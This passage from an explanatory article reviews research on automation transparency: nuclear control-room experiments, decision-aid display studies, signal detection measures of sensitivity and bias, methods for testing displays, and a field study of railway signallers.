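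In a 2023 meta-analysis of transparency experiments, Sargent, Walters and Wickens also found an overall benefit from transparency. Pooling results gives a better estimate of the average effect, but it can't separate the effects of kinds of information that the original experiments always showed together.

### Why the gains are hard to attribute

All 17 studies in van de Merwe and colleagues' review added information cumulatively. Suppose the first version of a display shows an agent's goal, the second adds its reasons and the third adds a forecast, and performance improves only with the third. The forecast might have worked as well without the reasons, or it might have been useless without them, so a designer with room for only one extra panel cannot tell which to choose.

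Most of these studies also varied the amount of information or the SAT level, and neither corresponds to one of the four purposes. For example, the fuller display of the Recommender, the aid for choosing between uncrewed vehicles, included calculations that explained its advice. These calculations also exposed particular errors, because a condition the Recommender had left out, such as rain, was missing from the graph. If people did better with this display, they might have understood the advice better or only found more of the mistakes.

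In the SAT experiments, performance and trust sometimes improved as researchers added levels. Skraaning and colleagues also argue that the experiments would have been more informative with a baseline condition that had none of the levels. They consider the evidence for better situation awareness sparse and the effects weak. The favourable trend is a reason to try transparency, but it gives little guidance on what to display.

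### Three experiments with nuclear control-room crews

The most realistic evidence comes from three experiments in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019). Licensed crews operated a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear power plant. The first two experiments concerned automation of individual components, and the third, automation that ran the plant.

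A nuclear plant contains many small automatic devices. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 presentation by Jamieson and Skraaning, the researchers list five kinds:

- interlocks, which block certain actions when they would be unsafe;
- controllers, which regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure;
- limitations, which keep the plant within its normal operating values;
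- protections, which do the same for values critical to safety;
- programs, which switch groups of components on or off in a set order.

Any of these can act without an operator's command. If a valve closes, the crew may have to work out whether a protection closed it, a program reached that step or the valve failed. The transparent displays in the first two experiments showed automatic activity next to the relevant component. Crews also had separate displays for monitoring controllers and programs in detail. Spoken and visual messages told them what the automation was doing.

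With this information, crews responded faster to minor and major disturbances and detected more deviations in the plant, such as alarms. They were also better at reaching their goals, for example completing every step of a start-up. They found the work less complex.

The second experiment also compared spoken messages that described only the automation's behaviour with messages that also diagnosed which equipment had failed and why. Crews reported better situation awareness with the diagnosis than with behaviour alone or no spoken feedback. In the first experiment, where messages gave no reason for a failure, transparency made no difference to reported awareness.

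This is one of the few findings about a particular purpose of transparency. It suggests that explaining a failure helps more than only announcing it, as the work on robots that failed to pick up objects also found. However, the crews rated their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues point out that the questionnaire may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than their knowledge, and a diagnosis could easily make a crew feel better informed.

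In the third experiment, the automation carried out procedures for the whole plant, taking it from a cold start to 50% reactor power. It also did basic monitoring, and the crew helped when something failed. In one condition, crews had to infer what the automation was doing from plant readings. In the other, they also had two dedicated displays showing the current step, planned actions, alerts and a history of the automation's actions.

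The extra displays made no difference to situation awareness, workload, goal achievement or crews' ratings of their own performance. Crews with the displays were worse at detecting deviations and checking information about the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that crews struggled to monitor the plant and the automation at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant.

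Putting transparency information on the main display is a sensible starting point, but the experiments don't show that designers should always do so, because they don't isolate the effect of placement. The first two also included some dedicated displays, and the third used a different kind of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning add that the operators were not used to automation running the whole plant. The researchers also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario complexity in the same study, which they describe as a "complicated experiment".

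Crews may also have needed the displays less than expected. The researchers searched the data for moments when crews had lost track of what was happening and identified 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, the researchers concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred. If crews could already follow the start-up from the plant readings, two more screens would mostly have given them more to read.

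Skraaning and Jamieson recommend caution in extending the results for components to automation that acts more like an agent, which includes AI agents. A list of everything an agent has done resembles the history display in the third experiment, and reading it takes time away from checking the work. For a coding agent, showing each change and its reason beside the affected code would be closer to the arrangement that helped the crews.

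### Does transparency make people agree too much?

The chief objection to transparency is that it leads people to accept advice whether or not it is right. In the camouflaged soldier experiments, explaining why an aid might err increased reliance even on poor aids. A detailed display could have the same effect if people take the amount of detail as a sign of quality.

In three early studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, people with more transparency accepted more of the automation's correct proposals and rejected more of its incorrect ones. A 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues with the Recommender also found more accurate decisions. Later studies with the same kind of task had less balanced results.

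Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six of their group's experiments comparing a sparse display with a fuller one. The fuller display helped people tell correct advice from incorrect, but almost all of this improvement came from a higher hit rate. The correct rejection rate did not improve significantly, and people became more biased towards agreeing with the advice. The fuller display also made correct decisions faster, lowered reported workload and raised trust.

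Response bias can rise even when people make fewer mistakes. If they accept more correct advice and exactly as much incorrect advice as before, they agree more often overall, which raises the usual measure of bias. To judge whether extra agreement does harm, a designer has to look at how often people accept correct advice, how often they accept incorrect advice, and how serious each kind of mistake is.

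In the first of the 2025 experiments, the hit rate was 88% with the sparse display and 92% with the fuller one. The Recommender was right in 80% of missions. Over 1,000 missions, 800 would have correct advice, and the higher hit rate would mean 32 more correct decisions. In the 200 missions with incorrect advice, the correct rejection rate would have to fall by 16 percentage points to cancel that gain. If accepting wrong advice did four times as much harm as rejecting correct advice, a fall of 4 points would be enough.

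The correct rejection rate was somewhat lower with the fuller display in that experiment, though the difference could have been due to chance. This would hardly matter for an aid that suggests film titles, but the designer of one that recommends drug doses would need much stronger evidence that users weren't accepting wrong advice.

The objection is therefore partly right. Fuller displays have generally helped people use correct advice, so the extra agreement isn't just blind acceptance. But they have not reliably helped people catch the automation's mistakes, which matters most for safety.

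### High and low reliability

A display might help more with errors when the automation makes many of them. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) with 193 participants, mostly students. Each completed 120 missions with a Recommender that was either 65% or 90% reliable. The researchers described it to participants as "only reasonably reliable" or "highly reliable", without giving them the figures.

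Half the participants had a medium display, which showed the Recommender's final scores for each vehicle. The other half had a fuller display that also showed which conditions the Recommender had considered and how much each had changed the score. Participants had to choose a vehicle and decide whether the information was accurate. A response counted as a hit only if both decisions were right, so nobody could score well just by agreeing.

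Participants using the medium display had a lower hit rate when the aid was less reliable, but reliability made no significant difference to the hit rate with the fuller display. The fuller display let participants see when an aid with a poor record had calculated correctly, so they did not have to reject good advice because of earlier mistakes. It therefore removed the extra disuse caused by low reliability.

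It also cut the average time for a correct decision from 18 seconds to 13.5 and reduced reported workload. Unlike the explanation in the soldier experiments, it did not raise trust. Participants trusted the more reliable aid more, whichever display they had (3.14 out of 5, compared with 2.30 for the less reliable aid).

The results for incorrect advice were less encouraging.

| Display | Reliability | Correct rejection rate |
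|---|---|---|
| Fuller | 65% | 76% |
| Fuller | 90% | 65% |
| Medium | 90% | 67% |

With the 90% reliable aid, participants rejected about as much incorrect advice whichever display they had. The fuller display did not increase misuse compared with the medium one, but it also didn't help people catch more of the aid's occasional mistakes. Gegoff and colleagues think participants checked the details less when the aid was mostly right, although they couldn't rule out that participants looked at the details and misunderstood them.

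The fall from 76% to 65% is not firm evidence. It was significant in a planned comparison, but the overall interaction between display and reliability was not significant. The 90% reliable aid also gave inaccurate information in only 12 of the 120 missions, and its recommendation was wrong in some or all of those, so each participant's correct rejection rate depended on at most 12 decisions.

The pattern is still worrying for designers. Organisations usually want to deploy automation that rarely makes errors, and those may be the systems where operators make least use of information they have to inspect case by case.

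The display's form may also have made errors hard to catch. When the Recommender overlooked a condition, the fuller display revealed this by leaving out a symbol, and people can easily fail to notice something missing. A list of every condition on the route, with "not included" beside the ones the Recommender had missed, would make such an error visible. The system would need a source of information separate from the faulty calculation to produce that list.

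### Letting operators choose

If people don't read the details they are given, they might pay more attention to details they ask for. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this idea, which they call adaptable transparency, in two experiments. Participants used the Recommender with the sparse display, with the fuller display, and with a choice between the two on each mission.

In the first experiment, 73 students studied each mission for six seconds before the advice appeared, rated the mission's difficulty and then, when they had a choice, selected a display. They chose the fuller display on only 39% of missions, and 12 students never chose it, although it took no longer to appear and did not clutter the screen.

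Students did ask for more information on missions they thought were difficult. On a ten-point scale of difficulty, they rated the missions on which they asked for it 5.5 on average, compared with 3.9 for missions on which they kept the sparse display. But they did not ask for it significantly more when the stakes were higher. They chose the fuller display on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, even though the researchers had told them that mistakes on high-risk missions would cost them more of their bonus.

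Having a choice of display did not make students more accurate than having either one all the time, and they reported a higher workload. However, the fuller display had not improved overall accuracy in this experiment either, so there was little benefit that a choice could have kept or increased. The researchers suspected that the six-second preview had made the fuller display less useful, or that switching displays between missions had kept students from learning to use it.

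They removed both features for the second experiment, with 88 new students. Each display now had its own block of 50 missions. In the block with a choice, the sparse display appeared first and students could open the fuller one at any time. They did so on 43% of missions, and 21 students never opened it. Again, the choice made students no more accurate than either fixed display, but it increased their trust compared with the sparse display.

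Practice mattered in this experiment. Students using the fuller display were better than those using the sparse one at telling correct advice from incorrect in the last block, but not in the first. A short trial could therefore lead a designer to abandon a useful display before people have learned to read it.

Letting people choose what information to open may still save time. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that compared opening information on demand with stepping through all of it in a fixed order. With on-demand access, people opened the extra information on 68% of trials and decided faster, with similar accuracy. But skipping compulsory screens can save time without helping people make better use of the information on them.

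These results are evidence against relying on a "details" button for anything essential. If a mistake would have severe consequences, the interface can show the relevant information automatically, since people in the first experiment did not reliably open it themselves. A button is better suited to details that help with difficult cases but aren't needed to notice a danger.

### Progressive disclosure

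Progressive disclosure is a more structured form of information on request. The interface first gives a short answer, then lets the user open further layers. For a stopped robot, the first layer might be "Trolley in the way", the second a camera image, and the third the sensor readings and planned route.

Springer and Whittaker explored this approach in 2019 with a program that estimated the emotion in people's writing. Users expected a version that showed how it worked to be better, but many no longer preferred it after using both. The details could be distracting and drew attention to the program's errors on individual words. The researchers suggested starting with simplified feedback and offering more detail when users want it.

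That advice needs changing for safety-critical systems. Hiding a small error at first may help someone learn how an emotion detector works, but the first layer of a sepsis alarm has to include any sign that could reverse the decision. "High risk, mainly because of heart rate" is a poor first layer if the second one contains "heart rate may be a typing error". A designer can check whether someone who reads only the first layer would choose differently after reading the rest and, if so, move the information that changes the choice into the first layer.

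### Adjusting to the operator's trust and workload

An interface could also automatically adjust how much information it shows, which researchers call adaptive transparency. Akash and colleagues described a system in 2020 that models trust and workload as hidden states and estimates them from how people respond to advice, including whether they accept it and how quickly. The system then shows the amount of information expected to best balance accuracy and speed.

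This could help with the problem in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment. If an operator had accepted 30 recommendations in a row without checking them, the interface might highlight the weakest part of the next calculation. If an operator kept rejecting good advice, the interface could show more of the evidence for it.

The estimates can mislead, though. Someone who accepts advice in three seconds may be trusting it blindly, or may be an expert looking at an easy case. The 30 recommendations might all have been correct. Extra details would then slow the expert down and, if this happened often, the expert would learn to dismiss them without reading. The interface needs some evidence about whether the advice was right before it treats agreement as overtrust.

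Frequent changes to the display could also interfere with learning, as the researchers suspected in the first adaptable experiment. It would be safer to keep each item in a fixed position and change only how prominent it is, so that operators always know where to look.

Hiding information when workload is high is risky because operators are often busiest when the automation is in trouble. If an interface had hidden secondary information when the China Airlines captain became absorbed in his airspeed, it might have hidden how close the autopilot was to its limit. An adaptive interface can reasonably hide routine explanations and past performance under pressure, but it should keep showing the current mode, any warning of an approaching limit and the action required, however busy the operator seems.

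## Testing whether the information does its job

Operators may ignore a warning that seems clear to its designer, or read it and do the wrong thing. A designer has to compare operators' decisions with and without the information to find out whether it helps. The right test depends on the information's purpose, because a display that explains the automation's odd behaviour well may still be useless for showing its performance limits.

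### A test for each purpose

| Purpose | What participants do | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviour | Respond to recorded or simulated incidents | Causes correctly identified; right responses chosen |
| Causes of error | Predict whether the automation will be right in new cases | Errors foreseen; correct outputs wrongly suspected |
| Reliability | Use the automation at several levels of accuracy | How closely reliance follows accuracy |
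| Performance limits | Supervise the automation as it nears a limit | Whether they act in time and do enough; unnecessary takeovers |

A test of explanations should include faults, cases where the automation responds correctly to a condition the participant can't see, and cases where it is in a mode the participant didn't expect. If every incident is a fault, a participant who always blames the automation gets full marks. The test should score the participant's diagnosis of the cause separately from the action they choose, because people can get one right without the other. For example, the crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft before its crash chose the right switches without knowing that MCAS existed.

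Average reliance is a poor measure of whether reliability information works. Suppose the ship-identification aid is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 55% in fog, and operators working by hand are right 75% of the time in both. With one display, operators accept 90% of the aid's answers in clear weather and 30% in fog. With another, they accept 90% and 80%. The second display produces more reliance, but the first is better because operators rely on the aid less in fog, when they are more accurate without it.

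*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates monitoring from intervention, which is useful when testing performance limits. Monitoring depends on whether the relevant cues are accessible, observable and timely, and on whether the person can notice them. Intervention requires the opportunity, ability and resources to act. A tester who records only that participants failed to prevent a collision can't tell whether monitoring or intervention failed. The Ethiopian Airlines crew used the cutout switches but couldn't turn the manual wheel, and a clearer display of the stabiliser would not have made the wheel easier to turn.

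Higher trust or satisfaction doesn't show that the information does its job. People can trust a robot more and still misdiagnose its faults, and a good display of reliability should lower their trust in a poor system. In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the fuller display raised average trust from 2.41 to 2.60 out of 5 and usability ratings from about 58 to 61 out of 100, but it barely changed the correct rejection rate, which measures how often students caught the aid's mistakes.

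### Calculating sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory can be used to separate better judgement from greater willingness to agree. It assumes that an operator finds each piece of advice more or less convincing and accepts it if it exceeds a personal threshold. Correct advice is more convincing on average, but some incorrect advice is more convincing than some correct advice. Sensitivity measures judgement as the distance between the average convincingness of correct and incorrect advice. Response bias measures willingness to agree as the position of the threshold.

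Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they become less willing to call an item faulty. A remedy meant to sharpen their eyesight would therefore fail.

The calculation requires the hit rate, H, and the false acceptance rate, F. F is the share of incorrect advice that the operator accepts, which equals one minus the correct rejection rate.

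d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. In Excel, the function is NORMSINV. A d′ of 0 means the operator can't tell correct advice from incorrect, and higher values mean greater sensitivity. A negative c means the operator leans towards accepting advice, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting it.

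Suppose an aid gives 1,000 pieces of advice, 900 of them correct. With a control display, operators accept 85% of the correct advice and 40% of the incorrect advice. Since z(0.85) is 1.036 and z(0.40) is −0.253, d′ is 1.29 and c is −0.39. The table compares these results with those for two invented displays.

| | Control | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted, out of 900 | 765 | 801 | 837 |
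| Incorrect advice accepted, out of 100 | 40 | 21 | 57 |
| Correct decisions, out of 1,000 | 825 | 880 | 880 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.29 | 2.03 | 1.30 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.39 | −0.21 | −0.83 |

Display A helps operators tell good advice from bad, while display B only makes them agree with the advice more often. Operators accept 21 pieces of incorrect advice with display A and 57 with display B, compared with 40 for the control. A designer who measured only accuracy would miss this difference, because both displays increase correct decisions from 825 to 880.

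The difference between the displays would become obvious if the aid were less accurate. If only 600 of the 1,000 pieces were correct and operators kept accepting the same shares of correct and incorrect ones, they would make 850 correct decisions with display A and 730 with display B. They would make 750 with the control, so display B would be worse than the control.

Real displays often change both measures. In the 2024 experiment, the fuller display raised d′ from 1.81 to 2.15 and moved c from −0.25 to −0.39. Students became better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice and more inclined to agree with the advice overall.

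Researchers have described the same experiment in opposite ways. Van de Merwe and colleagues say transparency made decisions more accurate in Bhaskara and colleagues' 2021 study, but Tatasciore and colleagues say transparency lowered both sensitivity and the correct rejection rate in that study. Both descriptions could be right, because if most advice is correct, people can make more correct decisions by agreeing with it more often, even while they get worse at spotting errors.

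*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) also criticizes the usual measures in AI research, accuracy and agreement, because neither shows how a design changes the amount of evidence people require. It compares AI that recommends an answer with "hypothesis-driven" AI, which helps people weigh the evidence for possible answers. People using hypothesis-driven AI required roughly as much evidence as they did without AI.

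### What 41,000 decisions with AI advice show

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on subjects including skin cancer, fake videos and news headlines. It found that people could not separate correct from incorrect AI advice well enough. Four of the datasets also had versions in which the AI explained its answer, which added about 50,000 decisions. The explanations had no clear overall effect on d′ or c.

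The researchers looked separately at cases in which the AI disagreed with the person's own answer. When the AI was right, people switched to its answer in 34% of cases, and when it was wrong, they kept their own in 80%. Those figures correspond to a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, a strong tendency to reject the advice. Tatasciore's students appeared to tend towards accepting advice, but their hit rate included advice they would have agreed with anyway, so hit rates from the two kinds of study are not comparable.

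By asking participants for their own answer before showing the advice, a tester can tell whether the advice persuaded them or they already agreed with it. But people may defend an answer once they have given it, so this method works best when operators would normally form their own view first.

Berger and colleagues also compared AI advice with an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge each case independently and a second person decides if they disagree. They calculated the results from judgements that people had already made without AI. This arrangement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, though it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

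When the AI was wrong, the arrangement was correct about 12 percentage points less often than people who received the advice directly. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. As with display B, a better average can hide worse results when the AI is wrong, and in a hospital those mistakes might matter much more than the average. The comparison is still useful for designers because a second opinion may help more than another panel on the screen.

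### Problems with the formulas

If a participant accepts every correct recommendation or rejects every incorrect one, z is infinite and d′ has no usable value. A common remedy is to replace a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials used to calculate that rate. Another is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false acceptances, and 1 to the number of trials for each rate, for every participant. Stanislaw and Todorov cite evidence that the second method may work better, although the first is more common.

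Neither remedy makes up for having too little data. If a participant receives only five pieces of incorrect advice and accepts none of them, the first method gives a false acceptance rate of 10%. Accepting one raises the rate to 20% and lowers d′ by 0.44, which is more than the effect of the fuller display in the 2024 experiment.

The formula for d′ also assumes that correct and incorrect advice have bell-shaped distributions of equal width. If they don't, a change in bias can look like a change in sensitivity. Researchers can test this assumption by having participants rate how sure they are, but not from accept-or-reject choices alone. They should also publish the hit and correct rejection rates, partly because some authors leave out the minus sign in c, which reverses its meaning.

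### Measuring awareness and workload

Information about limits and abnormal behaviour often has to improve situation awareness before it can improve decisions. To measure situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze a simulation at unexpected moments, hide the displays and ask factual questions, such as how fast a tank is losing water or what the automation will do next. They compare the answers with the simulator's data. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), participants instead rate their own understanding and the demands on their attention.

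The two methods can give different results. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a study of simulated missions combining crewed helicopters with drones, in which transparency improved awareness when measured by SAGAT but not by SART. Like the nuclear crews' ratings of their own awareness, SART may have measured confidence instead, since people don't know what they have missed. Answers to factual questions are therefore better evidence that a display has informed someone.

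Freezing a task interrupts the work, and if the same question keeps coming up, participants learn to watch the relevant gauge. Testers can vary the questions and run some sessions without freezes to see whether the freezes affect performance. In a working control room, where nobody can stop the plant, testers can ask brief questions during quiet periods.

Workload ratings are easier to collect. The most common questionnaire, NASA-TLX, covers mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and how well people think they did. Participants usually complete it after a task, so their ratings can miss a short period of high workload in a mostly easy task. Tatasciore and colleagues asked participants to rate their workload from 1 to 10 after every mission and gave them five seconds to answer.

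Eye tracking can pick up changes as they happen, but the results are harder to interpret. People may look at a display for longer because it confuses them or because they are finding something useful, so the longer looks in the squad-member experiment could mean either. Another experiment in the review found no change in eye movements or ratings. Eye tracking is most useful for checking whether participants looked at the information at all. Gegoff and colleagues could have used it to find out whether participants who missed errors had ignored the details or misunderstood them.

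### Designing the trial

The control display should be identical except for the information under test. Different participants should use the displays in different orders, because otherwise improvement from practice can look like a benefit of the information. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people were 70% accurate in their first block without automation, 81% to 82% with it and 84% in a second block without it. Comparing the automated blocks with only the first block would have made the automation look very helpful.

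Trials also need enough incorrect advice. A participant who truly rejects 70% of incorrect advice could easily score from 40% to 100% on five pieces. With 50 pieces, the likely range narrows to about 57% to 83%. The researchers in the 2024 experiment made the aid only 75% reliable partly so that they could include 50.

Real automation may fail much less often, and operators are less likely to notice rare failures. An aid with a 1% error rate would have to give 5,000 pieces of advice to produce 50 incorrect ones, which would take about 15 hours at the students' pace. It is more practical to give each participant a long run of correct advice followed by a single failure, and count how many people catch it. If a better display raised that share from 50% to 65%, a study would need about 170 people per display for an 80% chance of a significant result. A separate block with frequent errors can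 measure d′.

Participants should have a second task, as most operators would. Tatasciore and colleagues think their confidence labels may have failed to help because students had only one task and could check the advice themselves. In the experiments where graded alarms did help, participants had a second task, so they had more reason to depend on the alarms. Running the same trial with and without a second task would test this explanation.

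The research reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues is far from meeting these conditions. Twelve of the 17 experiments used non-experts, mostly students or local residents. Four used people with relevant experience: licensed nuclear operators in one, airline pilots in another and ordinary drivers in two. The paper on the remaining experiment did not state who took part.

Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. For their first experiment on adaptable displays, Tatasciore and colleagues calculated that 73 people, each using both fixed displays, would give a 95% chance of detecting a small to medium effect on accuracy. Detecting an effect half that size would require about four times as many people. A study of 10 people would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if it were more than twice as large as the one they expected, so failing to find a difference in such a small group is very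 weak evidence that there is none.

Experts are hard to recruit in those numbers. One compromise is to test all the designs on students, discard the poor ones, and then test the best one or two on operators. Students are a poor substitute, though, when the task depends on knowing the equipment. Experts also often supervise automation and step in when necessary, whereas students in these experiments mostly accept or reject one proposal at a time.

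The trial should continue after people have used the display for several weeks. The 2024 sessions lasted two hours, including training, which is too short to show whether people stop looking at a display or forget how to work without it. A follow-up can repeat the original test with new cases. Where it is safe, an organisation can also insert artificial errors into everyday work, much as airports add fake threats to the X-ray images that security staff check.

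### Railway signallers at work

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied railway signallers who had used Automatic Route Setting (ARS) for years. ARS sets train routes from the timetable on parts of the British railway network and decides which late trains go first. It doesn't indicate which route it will set next. Signallers can switch it off, block it on one section of track or set a route before it does.

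The researchers observed 21 signallers at four centres, all with at least five years' experience of ARS. In 24 sessions of 90 minutes each, they recorded the signaller's activity every five seconds. On average, signallers spent 48% of the time only monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or reading a newspaper. The time spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19% across individual signallers.

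The signallers also rated 19 statements about ARS. Those who intervened least were more likely to say that they trusted it, understood how it worked and knew why it made its decisions. Their ratings of its competence did not differ significantly from those of signallers who intervened a lot. Balfe and colleagues concluded that in real safety-critical work, understanding may matter more than reliability or competence, which laboratory studies emphasise.

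That conclusion goes too far. All the signallers used the same highly reliable system, so reliability could explain little of the difference between them. The comparison of interventions also included only eight signallers in the low group and five in the high group. The researchers tested 19 statements against three kinds of activity, and about three of those 57 comparisons would be significant by chance. Nine were, so some of the links are probably real, but it is impossible to say which.

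The study also doesn't show that intervening less was better. Balfe and colleagues treat interventions as disuse, but they did not record whether ARS would have chosen a bad route. Signallers who intervened often may have been correcting the kind of mistakes that others missed. One signaller's interventions also differed greatly between two sessions at the same workstation, although both reportedly ran smoothly, so a single 90-minute observation is a weak measure of someone's habits.

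The study revealed behaviour that a short laboratory task could easily miss. Signallers rarely switched ARS off. They worked alongside it and made brief corrections, whereas many experiments offer only a choice between automatic and manual control. They also alternated between watching closely, often between interventions, and sitting back. The longest anyone left the workstation was just under three minutes.

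On average, the signallers were neutral about the statement "I trust ARS", yet only one chose not to use it during an observation. All of them agreed that it performed well in normal conditions, but they strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption. The overall trust score did not show this difference, which signallers needed to know to decide when to step in.

A railway could test a new ARS display by introducing it at some centres a few months before others and comparing the centres over the same period. It would also need to log the route ARS was about to set each time a signaller intervened. Experienced signallers who did not know which display had been in use could then judge whether each intervention was necessary. They would also have to review a sample of the routes that nobody changed, since those would include the mistakes that signallers missed.
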